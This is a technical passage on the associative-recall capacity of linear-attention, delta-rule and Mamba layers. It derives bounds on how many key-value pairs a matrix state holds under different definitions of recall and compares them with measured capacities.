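The result in bits can also be compared directly with the state's storage limit. It is a lower bound on what the state holds, because log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model that gives the correct value a probability of 0.001 loses 10 bits on that query, compared with 4 bits for guessing evenly. Rescaling the model's scores by a single factor, fitted on separate lists, removes much of this penalty.

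Research on human visual memory has had similar problems with all-or-nothing counts. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* describes an experiment in which people had to detect colour changes. The usual formula gave a capacity of 3.8 items for large changes, but for small changes it suggested that people shown six items remembered none. Keshvari, van den Berg and Ma (2013), in *No Evidence for an Item Limit in Change Detection*, varied the size of the change and compared five models of memory. In the best-fitting model, memories become less precise as the number of items grows, and there is no fixed limit on how many items a person can hold. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* also supports graded memory and concludes that the standard count is inappropriate for change-detection tasks.

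Recall in linear attention is a matter of degree, because a read returns the stored value plus noise. In the earlier forget-gate example, the query for A returned (0.5, 0.6), with 0.5 for the correct value and 0.6 for the wrong one. The accuracy score is the same for this near miss as for a complete loss of the correct value. The number of stored pairs inferred from accuracy therefore depends on how hard the test makes it to pick the correct value, as well as on the state.

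A count based on a simplification can still be useful. Naim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an unrecognised word was never stored, was erased or had only faded. They also measured how many words people could recall freely at two presentation speeds. The number recalled from lists of the same length differed between the speeds, but the results fell on practically the same curve when plotted against the estimated number of words in memory.

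### Three readings of one curve

Testing a model at several loads gives an accuracy curve, which papers reduce to a single capacity in different ways. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume v = 4,096.

| Pairs presented (n) | Accuracy | Recalled pairs (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 31.0 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 44.8 |
| 128 | 0.40 | 51.2 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 53.7 |

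One measure of the number of stored pairs is the load at which accuracy falls to a threshold such as 90%. That load is between 32 and 64 pairs. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, which suits loads that double each time, gives about 38. A second measure is the largest number of pairs recalled, about 54. A third is the load at which accuracy falls to one half, about 102.

| Reading | Capacity | Pairs presented at that point | Pairs recalled at that point |
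|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threshold | 38 | 38 | 34 |
| Largest recalled count | 54 | 256 | 54 |
| Half accuracy | 102 | 102 | 51 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the threshold and half-accuracy readings are numbers of pairs presented, while the largest count is the number of pairs recalled. At the half-accuracy point, the model recalls 51 of 102 pairs, close to the largest count of 54.

The threshold suits users who need to know how long a list can be before the model's answers become unreliable. Calculating a generalisation factor also requires the threshold, because the factor depends on whether recall still meets a criterion. The result is sensitive to that criterion. On this curve, a 95% criterion gives 34 pairs and a 99% criterion gives only 20. Requiring every answer in a list to be correct is stricter still. If errors are independent, a model with 97% accuracy on 32 pairs gets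 the whole list right only 38% of the time.

The largest recalled count is a suitable measure of how much the state holds. Lindqvist and Orvieto's figure of one pair per 32 numbers in the state counts retrieved pairs, so the comparable figure from this curve is 54, not 38 or 102. The count can't exceed the number of pairs presented, so a perfect score on 16 pairs shows only that the model can store at least 16. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* states that a formula used with people is likewise valid only if the list is longer than the person's capacity. In the table, the largest count comes from the longest list, so a longer list might give a higher count.

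*The reliability of estimating visual working memory capacity* reports both the maximum and the mean count across list lengths. The mean is a poor choice for models tested over a wide range of list lengths. Here it is 39, and adding a list of 8 pairs would lower it to 34 even though the model hasn't changed. The maximum tends to be too high because it is the largest of several noisy counts, but this bias is smaller.

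The half-accuracy point is useful for comparing models and fitting theoretical curves. Accuracy is usually falling steeply there, so a small error in measured accuracy barely shifts the point. It also doesn't depend on the rare errors that decide whether a model passes a 99% threshold. When there are few possible values, the point should be taken where accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%. For 16 values this is 53%, the accuracy at which k = n/2.

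None of the three can be worked out from the others without the curve, so a paper should give the accuracy at every load tested. Readers also need to know:

- the number of possible values, and whether the model chose among all tokens or only those in the list
- the number of lists and the number of queries per list
- the number of training runs, and whether the results are means or the best run
- whether one model was tested at every load or a separate model was trained for each
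- the state size, the capacity criterion and the method of interpolation

### Gradual decline and sharp cutoffs

Accuracy declines gradually even when a model can store only a fixed number of pairs, so a gradual decline is not evidence against a fixed limit. A model that always stores exactly 54 pairs has perfect accuracy up to 54 pairs, then 84% at 64, 42% at 128 and 21% at 256. The last two figures almost match the invented curve, but the invented model falls to 97% at 32 pairs and 70% at 64. Measurements near the start of the decline are therefore the most informative for telling a fixed limit from interference.

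Interference leads to early errors because, as Zhong and colleagues calculate, the ratio of noise to signal grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs and shrinks in proportion to the dimension of the key vectors. Koren and colleagues derive an accuracy curve for a simplified Mamba layer with one query per list:

a ≈ Φ(√(C/n) − √(2 ln V))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V is the vocabulary size, and C is the product of the layer's two dimensions. The approximation applies when n is much larger than either dimension. With a vocabulary of 8,192, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the load grows about 3.5 times, whatever the value of C. Under a fixed limit, the load must grow ninefold for the same drop. Interference thus causes errors sooner than a fixed limit does, and accuracy then falls faster.

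*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp cutoff for the number of associations p that a d-by-d matrix can store, given by p log p = d²/2. This threshold applies in the limit of large d and assumes the best matrix for a given set of associations, whereas a linear-attention layer has to build its matrix one pair at a time, before it has seen the rest of the list. The threshold is also the largest number of associations that can all be stored at once, while average accuracy still counts the pairs recalled correctly from longer lists. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) states more generally that capacity "depends sharply on how retrieval is defined".

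Averaging accuracy over training runs can hide a sharp cutoff. If half the runs fail above 32 pairs and the other half above 128, the mean accuracy at 64 pairs is 50%, although no single run scores near that. Plotting each run separately shows the cutoffs.

### Plateau or fall

In the invented curve, the recalled count levels off at 51 to 54 pairs even as accuracy drops from 40% to 21%. This plateau is hard to see from the accuracy alone. If accuracy at 256 pairs were 10% instead, the count would fall to about 26, and the model would recall fewer pairs from the longer list than from a shorter one.

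A plateau means that the model stores some pairs well by storing others poorly or not at all. A delta-rule layer can do this by favouring recent pairs, and a trained model might learn to write only some of the pairs it reads. Accuracy by list position helps to identify these patterns.

Interference makes the count fall when the layer writes every pair with equal strength, because each new pair damages all the others. In Koren and colleagues' formula, with the same vocabulary of 8,192, the count peaks when accuracy is about 76%. By the time accuracy reaches 10%, the count is little more than a third of its peak.

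A full state is a less likely explanation when accuracy suddenly drops to almost zero. A model that can store 32 pairs could ignore the last 16 of a 48-pair list and still answer 67% of queries correctly. If it scores near chance instead, it is more likely that training failed at that load or that the model learned a procedure that doesn't work there.

Telling a plateau from a fall takes more data than measuring either count alone, because an error of one percentage point corresponds to more pairs on a longer list. With 1,000 independent queries per load, the invented counts of 51.2 and 53.7 have standard errors of 2.0 and 3.3 pairs, so the true count could be rising, level or falling. Variation between runs can also produce a false trend. In Boesch and Wee's first three runs of a gated DeltaNet layer without a convolution, the mean count fell from 15.5 pairs on lists of 16 to 13.6 on lists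 of 32. With 20 runs on the longer lists, the mean was 16.0, which no longer showed a fall.

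## How many pairs a state of a given size should hold

Theory papers give two very different answers for how many pairs a d-by-d matrix can hold. Schlag and colleagues put the limit at d pairs, which is 64 for a 64-by-64 matrix. The threshold in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* grows almost as fast as d² and is about 350 pairs for the same matrix. Both answers are correct because the papers define recall differently. Schlag and colleagues require the matrix to return the value vector without error, while the other paper only requires the right value to score above every other candidate.

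The matrix has d² entries. Returning one value vector exactly means getting d numbers right, so d² entries are enough for d pairs. But picking the right value out of 4,096 candidates takes only 12 bits, however long the vectors are, so the matrix could plausibly do this for far more than d pairs.

### Returning the value vector

For plain linear attention, the limit of d comes from the need for orthogonal keys. If the layer could compute its matrix from the whole list at once, the keys would only have to be linearly independent. The limit would still be d, because at most d vectors can be linearly independent in d dimensions.

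Rux, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) prove a similar limit in *Quasi Linear Kernel Attention with Infinite Capacity*. They consider the weight that each query gives to each stored value. For n pairs, these weights form an n-by-n table, and perfect recall makes it the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A linear-attention layer with d-dimensional keys produces tables of rank at most d, while the identity has rank n. The squared error of the table is therefore at least n − d, whatever keys and queries the model learns. With 100 pairs and 64 dimensions, it is at least 36.

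Random keys cause errors well before that point. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d. When the layer reads one key, each of the other n − 1 values leaks into the result in proportion to its key's overlap, and adds about 1/d to the squared length of the noise. The ratio of noise to signal is then

noise / signal ≈ (n − 1)/d ≈ n/d

Zhong and colleagues derive the same ratio for Gaussian keys and values. They conclude that reliable recall needs a key dimension at least on the order of the number of pairs.

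With random keys, the noise at n = d is as long as the stored value, so d is only a rough scale for capacity, and recall is noisy even before n reaches it. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures recall quality by the cosine between the returned vector and the stored one. For random keys, its formula becomes 1/√(1 + n/d), which is 0.71 at n = d. A cosine of 0.95 requires about 9.3 dimensions per pair, so 64 dimensions can hold only about 7 pairs at that quality.

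### Choosing the value from a list

A recall test checks only which candidate wins. Suppose the keys, the values and the M candidates are all random unit vectors in d dimensions, and the layer uses plain addition. M equals the value vocabulary v if every possible value is a candidate. A query for k_i returns

r = v_i + Σ_(j≠i) (k_j · k_i) v_j

The model then scores each candidate u by its dot product with r. For the right value, u = v_i, the score is

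1 + Σ_(j≠i) (k_j · k_i)(v_j · v_i)

which averages 1. For a wrong candidate it is

u · v_i + Σ_(j≠i) (k_j · k_i)(v_j · u)

which averages 0. Each term in the sum is the product of two independent overlaps. Both have variance 1/d, so the product has variance 1/d², and n − 1 such terms add up to a variance of about n/d². The standard deviation of a wrong score is then

σ ≈ √n / d

The returned vector can thus contain more noise than signal and still give the right answer, because the noise spreads over d directions and only a small part of it points toward any one candidate.

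The right value still has to beat the luckiest of M − 1 wrong candidates. The chance that a normal variable exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The highest of M draws lies near the point where M e^(−x²/2) = 1, which is x = √(2 ln M). A typical pair wins as long as this highest wrong score stays below 1:

√(2 ln M) × √n / d < 1, or n < d² / (2 ln M)

For d = 64 and M = 4,096, the limit is 4,096/(2 × 8.32), or about 246 pairs. At that load, the squared length of the noise is almost four times that of the value, and the cosine between the returned and stored vectors is only 0.46. If recall requires returning the stored vector itself, it fails at far fewer pairs than this limit.

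The score of the right value also fluctuates with standard deviation σ, so accuracy declines gradually around this limit and is about 50% at 246 pairs. The curve that Koren and colleagues derived for a simplified Mamba layer also reaches half accuracy at d²/(2 ln M). On that curve the recalled count peaks at about 136 pairs, close to the 128 implied by Lindqvist and Orvieto's measurement of one pair per 32 numbers.

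The derivation makes two approximations. It ignores the term u · v_i, whose variance of 1/d is about a quarter of n/d² at this size, so the true limit should be lower. It also uses √(2 ln M) = 4.1 for the highest of 4,096 draws, when the typical value is nearer 3.6, so the true limit should be higher. The two errors roughly cancel for d = 64, but not for a much smaller matrix, where the formula overestimates the limit.

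Another assumption is that the vectors are random, whereas a real model learns them. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses key overlap with the Welch bound, which sets a minimum on the overlap among more than d vectors in d dimensions. For a vocabulary of 4,096 keys in 64 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap can't fall below 0.124, and random vectors already have 0.125. Training can remove the few unusually large overlaps, but it can hardly lower the average noise unless the key vocabulary is small.

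### Getting every pair right

The limit of 246 pairs is for a typical query. If every pair in the list has to be right, the least fortunate one sets the limit. The lowest of the n right scores falls about √(2 ln n) standard deviations below 1, and it still has to beat its strongest rival:

1 − σ√(2 ln n) > σ√(2 ln M)

If the candidates are just the n values in the list, then M = n and the condition becomes

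n < d² / (8 ln n)

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves that the plain sum of outer products gets every pair right, with probability approaching 1, as long as d²/(n ln n) stays above 8. It adds that no smaller constant works here. The constant rises from 2 to 8 because there are two equal margins of noise to cover instead of one, and doubling the margin quadruples the required d².

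With 64 dimensions and 4,096 candidates, the condition allows about 82 pairs, a third of the number at which a typical query still succeeds. This is one reason capacity is so much lower when measured at 99% accuracy than at 50%.

### The best possible matrix

Plain addition is only one way to fill a matrix. Two papers from 2026 calculate what the best possible matrix could hold. They assume that:

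- the keys and values are independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions
- the candidates are exactly the n stored values
- every pair has to beat all its rivals
- the matrix can depend on the whole list in any way
- d and n are both very large

Under these assumptions, *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* proves a sharp threshold at

d² / (n ln n) = 2

A suitable matrix almost certainly exists above this ratio and almost certainly does not exist below it. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* gives the same cutoff as p log p = d²/2, where p is the number of pairs. The logarithm in both papers is natural, because it comes from the maximum of n Gaussian draws, which grows as √(2 ln n). For d = 64 the threshold is about 350 pairs, whereas a base-2 logarithm would give 256.

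*Factual recall* also gives a short argument for why p log p is the quantity to compare with d². A matrix chosen without regard to the list gets any one pair right with probability 1/p. If the pairs were independent, it would get all of them right with probability (1/p)^p, or e^(−p ln p). Choosing the d² free entries to fit the list can make up for this tiny probability only while p ln p is at most of the order of d².

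The pairs are not independent, because they all compete against the same set of values. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* avoids this dependence by giving each key its own set of competing values. A statistical physics calculation gave the constant 1/2 for this easier version, and a rigorous proof followed. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* contains the proof for the original problem.

That proof also shows how to get from the plain sum's constant of 8 down to 2. At constant 2, the plain sum gets almost every pair right, and the construction reserves a small share of the dimensions to raise the scores of the pairs that fail. The proof also shows that no matrix can do better. Getting every pair right requires each right score minus each competing wrong score to be positive. Once the list is too long, some sum of these differences with positive weights is zero for every matrix, so no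 matrix can make them all positive.

Matrices trained on the task behave similarly. In a plain sum, the scores for the correct answers vary widely, and some are too low. The trained matrices in *Factual recall* bring these scores close to a single value, just above the highest wrong score. They can also do this at lower rank. The threshold falls only from 0.50 to 0.46 when the matrix has half its full rank, and to 0.31 at a quarter. The paper proves that low-rank matrices can reach these lower thresholds in the original problem, but it is still unknown whether they could exceed them there.

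These results are exact only in the limit, and matrices of practical size are far from it. In simulations, *Sharp Capacity Thresholds* finds that small matrices hold more than the formula predicts, and conjectures a correction:

d² ≈ n (2 ln n − 3 ln ln n)

For d = 64, this gives about 570 pairs instead of 350. Simulations support the conjecture well, with a fitted coefficient of −2.97 compared with the conjectured −3, but nobody has proved it. For layers of this size, the theorem is best read as a statement about how capacity grows with d. The theorem also assumes as many candidates as pairs, so it doesn't quite describe a recall test with a few hundred pairs and 4,096 candidates.

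### Settling for a short list of candidates

A layer in the middle of a network may only need to put the right value among the top few candidates, since later layers can narrow them down. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* also studies this weaker goal. The criterion requires the right value's score to exceed the average score of the highest-scoring fraction r of the rivals, which guarantees the right value a place in the top fraction r.

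The logarithm then disappears, and the number of pairs grows in full proportion to d². The paper derives the critical ratio of n to d² as

α_c(r) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, and κ is the average of the top fraction r of that distribution. For r = 1%, κ is 2.67 and the ratio is 0.123, or about 505 pairs for d = 64. For r = 10%, the ratio is 0.246, or about 1,007 pairs. Below these loads, a matrix trained for this goal meets it for all but a vanishing fraction of the keys.

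A single layer with a low recall score may therefore still have narrowed down the choice considerably, which its log-loss would show.

### What the delta rule changes

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes the delta rule as a better way to write to the plain outer-product memory that Kohonen studied in 1972. Each write is one gradient step on the squared difference between the value and what the matrix currently returns for the key. The rule therefore has the stricter goal of returning the value vector, and the limit of d pairs for that goal still applies.

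The benefit is clearest when a key appears again with a new value. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026; TTT means test-time training) simulates this in 128 dimensions by storing an old value under a key, then a new one, using a slightly noisy copy of the key each time. The score is the returned vector's cosine with the new value minus its cosine with the old one. Without noise, the delta rule scored 0.999, so the new value had replaced the old. Plain addition stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level because it holds both values equally. The delta rule's advantage shrank to 0.384 at a noise level of 0.10 and 0.128 at 0.20, because it erases only what is stored under the key it is given.

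For a list of different keys, the effect depends on which definition of recall one uses. With random keys and full write strength (β = 1), each new pair erases on average 1/d of every earlier one. After m further pairs, the share that remains is

(1 − 1/d)^m

For d = 64, this share is 36% after 64 further pairs and 2% after 245. The vector the matrix returns still has a length of about 1, so a random candidate's score has a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, and the highest of 4,096 such scores is about 0.51. A pair can be recalled until its share falls below 0.51, after about 43 further pairs. On a list of 246, the delta rule at full strength would recall little more than the last 43 pairs, while plain addition recalls about half the list.

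The ranking reverses when the rules are judged by how accurately they return the vector, so neither rule is better in general. On the same list, the average squared error is about 3.8 for plain addition and 1.5 for the delta rule.

The delta rule can also write at less than full strength. With β = 0.1, the oldest of the 246 pairs keeps 68% of its original strength, and as β approaches zero the delta rule becomes plain addition. Training can adjust β and the key vectors to suit the test, and Lindqvist and Orvieto's trained DeltaNet and linear-attention layers had similar capacities.

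*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) proposes a delta rule that corrects only one number per pair, the score that the key gives to its own value. The damage that one pair does to another then depends on their key overlap multiplied by their value overlap, whereas with plain addition and the ordinary delta rule it depends only on the key overlap. For random vectors, the product is typically 1/d, compared with 1/√d for the key overlap alone. Each pair imposes one equation on the matrix instead of d, so up to d² pairs could have exactly the right score. Recall can still be wrong, because the equations don't constrain the scores of rival values.

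### What feature maps change

Many linear-attention layers first pass keys and queries through a fixed function called a feature map. If the map turns a d-dimensional key into L features, the matrix has L rows, and L replaces d in the orthogonal-key limit. Rux and colleagues prove that the capacity of such a layer, in their sense of reproducing the identity table, is at most L, and that the capacity of softmax attention is unlimited.

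A larger L requires a larger state. One of the feature maps in Ghriss and Chakraborty multiplies each key by itself, which squares every overlap, so an overlap of 0.125 becomes 0.016. The map turns 64 dimensions into 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 features. With 64-dimensional values, the state grows from 4,096 numbers to 133,120, or 32.5 times. For random keys, the average squared overlap falls from 1/d to 3/(d(d + 2)), which is about 22 times lower when d = 64. The layer can therefore hold about 22 times as many pairs at the same noise level, but about a third fewer for each number in its state. Because the map can add capacity without adding trainable weights and still use memory less efficiently, comparisons between such layers should use the state size S, not the key dimension.

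Adding more features also can't separate keys that the similarity measure treats as alike. Zhang and colleagues split the noise into two parts. One comes from having a finite number of random features and shrinks as that number grows. The other comes from real similarity between the stored keys and remains even with infinitely many features. Only different key vectors or a different similarity measure can reduce it.

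The exponential in softmax attention corresponds to a feature map with infinitely many features. Zhong and colleagues estimate its noise-to-signal ratio, with the usual scaling by √d, as

n / exp(2(√d − 1))

For d = 64, the denominator is e^14, or about 1.2 million, compared with 64 for linear attention. Softmax attention has to keep every key and value because a finite matrix cannot hold its infinitely many features.

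### The bit-count ceiling

The limits described so far depend on how a layer writes and reads. The number of bits in the state sets a further limit that applies to any method. The values in a list of n pairs take n log₂ v bits, so a 64-by-64 matrix of 32-bit numbers can hold at most 10,922 pairs when v = 4,096. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is 5,461.

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) states what happens beyond the ceiling. If a state of B bits has to cover n values of b bits each, it holds on average at most B/n bits about the value that a query asks for. The error rate is then at least

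1 − B/(nb) − 1/b

For 20,000 pairs in the same 32-bit matrix, the bound is 37%, however well the model is designed or trained. The bound assumes that the values are independent and the model writes its state before it receives the question. Standard recall tests meet both conditions.

The ceiling is so high that it rarely limits how many pairs a state holds. At the threshold for the best matrix, n ln n = d²/2, the list contains n log₂ n bits, which equals d²/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per number in the matrix. This figure doesn't depend on the vocabulary size, because with more candidates the matrix holds fewer pairs but each pair carries more information. Even a perfect linear memory uses only about 2% of the bits in a state stored as 32-bit numbers.

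Measured use is even lower. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) compared recall in Mamba, gated linear attention and a linear transformer against a similar information bound. The best architecture averaged about 0.04% of that bound. The paper attributes the gap to imperfect encoding and to other information the state has to carry. The tests also contributed, because sequences of 32 or 64 tokens can't contain enough pairs to fill a large state.

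The table compares the limits for d = 64. M is 4,096 except in the two rows on the best matrix, where the candidates are the stored values.

| What counts as recall | How the matrix is filled | Limit | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector at cosine 0.95, random keys | Plain addition | d/9.3 | 7 |
| Exact value vector, orthogonal keys | Plain addition | d | 64 |
| Right choice for every pair | Plain addition | d² = 2n(√ln M + √ln n)² | 82 |
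| Right choice for a typical pair | Plain addition | d²/(2 ln M) | 246 |
| Right choice for every pair | Best matrix | n ln n = d²/2 | 350 |
| Right value in the top 1%, nearly every pair | Best matrix | 0.123 d² | 505 |
| Any, with 32-bit numbers | Any method | 32 d²/log₂ M | 10,922 |

The row for a typical pair is the most useful for predicting a recall score, because it matches what the test measures and doesn't assume a matrix chosen with knowledge of the whole list. A claim that a model "exceeds its theoretical capacity" often means only that its recall passed d, which is unsurprising under this definition of recall.

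### Hopfield networks

The same question arose for Hopfield networks, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982. A Hopfield network has N neurons that are either on or off, and it stores whole patterns of activity by adding up their outer products. Given a damaged pattern, it updates its neurons until they settle, ideally on the original. In 1985 Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that it can store about 0.14N random patterns. *Enhancing associative memory recall and storage capacity using confocal cavity QED* (2020) shows that beyond that point the network settles on states that no longer resemble the stored patterns. It also shows that another rule, the pseudo-inverse, avoids this problem by making each stored pattern an exact resting state. A capacity proportional to N is not directly comparable to one near d², because the network has to restore all N bits of each pattern, while a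 recall test requires only one choice from a list. In bits, 0.14N patterns come to 0.14N², which grows with the number of connections, just as the capacity of a linear memory grows with the number of entries in its matrix. Later versions, called dense associative memories, replaced the sum of outer products with a steeper function and can store exponentially many patterns. The exponential in softmax attention is a function of this kind.

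## Measured capacity in recurrent models

The number of pairs that a trained fixed-state model recalls grows roughly in proportion to its state size. The most direct evidence comes from Lindqvist and Orvieto, who varied the state from 256 to 4,096 numbers and scaled the lists of pairs by the same factor. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state.

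### One pair for every 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto's baseline model has a width of 64 (the length of each token's vector) and four heads. A head is a separate memory inside a layer, with its own keys, values and matrix. Each matrix is 16 by 16, so the state has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 numbers. They trained six fixed-state designs on MQAR at four list lengths, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The number of recalled pairs approached 32. Softmax attention solved the task in every setting.

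Further tests used widths of 32 and 128, which give state sizes (S) of 256 and 4,096 numbers. The capacities of linear attention and DeltaNet roughly matched S/32, which is 8 pairs for the smaller state and 128 for the larger. Accuracy fell smoothly as the lists grew, as expected if each added pair increases interference.

Changing the number of weights at a fixed state size made little difference, so the extra weights of a wider model don't explain the improvement. The layout of the state also mattered little. That comparison used plain linear attention, with widths from 32 to 512, 1 to 16 heads, and ratios of key dimension to value dimension from 1:4 to 4:1. Each model trained on S/16 pairs, twice as many as it was likely to recall, and most configurations recalled close to S/32 pairs.

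The random-vector calculation for a single matrix explains why the layout matters so little. In a head with d_k-dimensional keys and d_v-dimensional values, every other stored pair adds noise with variance 1/(d_k d_v) to a candidate's score. With h heads, the right value gets a score of 1 from each, or h in total, and the noise variances add up to h/(d_k d_v). Relative to the squared signal, the variance per stored pair is

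h/(d_k d_v) ÷ h² = 1/(h d_k d_v) = 1/S

In the experiment, the number of heads and the key and value dimensions affected capacity only through the state size, except in narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided layouts with few heads. The narrow models were probably exceptions because a width of 32 leaves too few dimensions to tell 4,096 values apart, even when the model reads from its state with little noise.

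The lopsided layouts also help test an older claim that the key dimension limits capacity. Schlag and colleagues made this claim in 2021 and used synthetic retrieval tasks to show the errors that appear beyond the limit. At a fixed state size, changing the key-to-value ratio from 1:4 to 4:1 makes the keys four times as long. If the key dimension alone set the limit, the number of recalled pairs should have risen about fourfold. It mostly stayed the same, because the older limit applies only to exact retrieval.

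### Predicting a layer of a language model

With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, plain linear attention recalled about one pair for every 36 numbers in its state. Lindqvist and Orvieto used this ratio to predict that one layer of their language models, with 131,072 numbers in its state and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, could store about 3,600 pairs.

The prediction was tested by training single layers of that size on recall, with the number of pairs raised gradually to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs (84.0%) and linear attention 3,018 (73.7%), 4% and 16% below the prediction, respectively. These results are close for a state 32 times larger than 4,096 numbers. But the test could detect an overestimate more easily than an underestimate, because no model could recall more than the 4,096 pairs it was given.

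A copying test suggests that linear attention's state could hold more than the 3,018 pairs measured in the recall test. A single layer reads a sequence of random tokens and then reproduces it, receiving the correct previous token at each step. There are no explicit keys, so the layer has to learn how to address each token. Across four model widths, with a vocabulary of 4,096, the number of correct tokens was about S/30. At the size of the language-model layer, linear attention reproduced 3,743 of 4,096 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. The same amount of state held more items than in the recall test, and each item carried more information. One possible reason is that the layer couldn't write to its state while reproducing the sequence, whereas the filler and queries in a recall sequence can add noise to the state.

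In the smaller copying tests, all six designs came within about 6% of linear attention at equal state size. At the larger size, two of them fell far behind. These were a form of gated linear attention and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which adds the delta rule. Both have a separate forget factor for each key dimension, while the other gated designs have one per head. Lindqvist and Orvieto inspected the forget factors and found that many key dimensions lost half their content in less than one token, which made those parts of the state useless for copying a long list.

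The table divides the state that remains by the number of tokens recalled.

| Design | Tokens recalled of 4,096 | State lost to fast forgetting | Remaining numbers per recalled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 | None | 35 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | None | 35 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 | None | 36 |
| Gated linear attention, one factor per head | 3,428 | None | 38 |
| Gated linear attention, one factor per key dimension | 2,738 | 30.7% | 33 |
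| KDA | 1,988 | 43.7% | 37 |

The recalled counts differ by a factor of almost two, but the last column ranges only from 33 to 38, so most of the difference comes from how much of each model's state remained usable. Only one model was trained per design, and another run might leave a different share of the state unusable.

### Bits per number in the state

Converting pairs into bits makes results with different vocabularies comparable. At 12 bits per value, one pair per 32 numbers is 12/32 = 0.375 bits per number. If half of the larger vocabulary of 32,768 is values, each value takes 14 bits, and one pair per 36 numbers is 14/36 = 0.39 bits per number.

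| Test by Lindqvist and Orvieto | Possible answers | Numbers per recalled item | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, small states | 4,096 | 32 | 0.375 |
| Recall, larger vocabulary | 16,384 | 36 | 0.39 |
| Recall, 131,072 numbers, DeltaNet | 16,000 | 38 | 0.37 |
| Recall, 131,072 numbers, linear attention | 16,000 | 43 | 0.32 |
| Copying, small states | 4,096 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Copying, 131,072 numbers, linear attention | 32,000 | 35 | 0.43 |

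The state sizes in this table span a factor of 512, yet the bits per number stay between 0.32 and 0.43. This suggests that the state size limits how much information a model can store and that, as the noise calculation predicts, the model can store fewer pairs when the vocabulary is larger.

The evidence on vocabulary is weaker than the evidence on state size because it rests on two vocabularies and rounded ratios. If vocabulary had no effect on the number of pairs, the second row would be 14/32 = 0.44 instead of 0.39. But the approximate accuracy curve from Koren and colleagues predicts an effect of about the size measured. For a linear-attention matrix, it gives a maximum of one recalled pair per 30.1 numbers with 4,096 candidates and one per 34.4 with 16,384. The measured ratios of 32 and 36 are both about 5% worse.

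The best possible linear memory would hold about 0.72 bits per number, so the trained models reach roughly half of that. Most of the gap arises because these layers have to write each pair before seeing the whole list. For plain addition with random vectors, the same curve gives 12/30.1 = 0.40 bits per number, and the trained models are close to that. Training better keys for the same update rule would probably gain little on lists of random pairs.

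The conversion slightly overstates how much stored information a score guarantees. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly on a list of S/16 pairs. The answers alone don't show which half is right, and this uncertainty lowers the guaranteed amount by one bit per question, from 6 bits per pair presented to 5, or 0.31 bits per number. But the model may hold partial information about the values it gets wrong, which the conversion doesn't include.

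Natural text is easier to store than random tokens because parts of it are predictable. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single DeltaNet layers to copy natural text instead of random tokens, the layers reproduced more tokens with the same state size. The number of tokens reproduced still grew with the state size.

### Enlarging the state with a second key

Triadic linear attention tests the link between state size and capacity with a different construction. Each token gets a second key vector k′ with E dimensions, and the layer writes the product of the key, the second key and the value. The state becomes a block of d × E × d numbers. The layer reads it with two queries:

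o_t = Σ_s (q_t · k_s)(q′_t · k′_s) v_s

Each other stored pair now interferes in proportion to the product of two overlaps. For random unit vectors, the average square of that product is 1/d × 1/E = 1/(dE), compared with 1/d for a single key. The layer should therefore hold E times as many pairs at the same noise level, in a state E times as large. Because the two keys can vary independently, this uses the state more efficiently than multiplying a key by itself, which lowers the number of pairs stored per state entry by about a third.

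*Triadic Linear Attention* tests a deliberately simple model on MQAR. The model has two layers, each with four heads and 16-dimensional keys and values, and no convolution, forget gate or delta rule. Each input token contains a key and its value side by side, so the model doesn't have to learn to pair them. The queries never write to the state. A low score therefore reflects storage limits more directly than it does in most versions of the test.

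The experiment tested values of E from 1 to 16, which give each layer a state of 1,024 to 16,384 numbers, on lists of 32 to 4,096 pairs. Each combination had 25 training runs. Each time E doubled, the model reached the same accuracy on lists roughly twice as long, so the model with E = 16 stored about 16 times as many pairs as ordinary linear attention, with only 8% more weights outside its embeddings. This agrees with Lindqvist and Orvieto's finding that capacity depends much more on the size of the state than on the number of weights.

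### Recall scaling in Mamba

Koren and colleagues found a similar relation in Mamba. They trained single-layer models over a grid of embedding dimensions D and state dimensions N, for example with 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024. Halving one dimension and doubling the other left accuracy about the same. All the results for a given test fell close to one curve:

a ≈ Φ(√(DN/(cn + N)) − √(2 ln V))

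This refines their single-query formula by adding a term N, which matters for short lists, and a constant c, which depends on the test. With one query at the end, c = 1. In MQAR, c is about 5/4 because the layer keeps writing while it reads filler and queries, which makes recall noisier for later queries.

The theory covers a simplified Mamba without gates or nonlinearities. The full model followed the same kind of curve with c about half as large, which means it stored about twice as many long-list pairs for the same D and N. Koren and colleagues fitted that constant to the data rather than deriving it, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it is for the simplified model.

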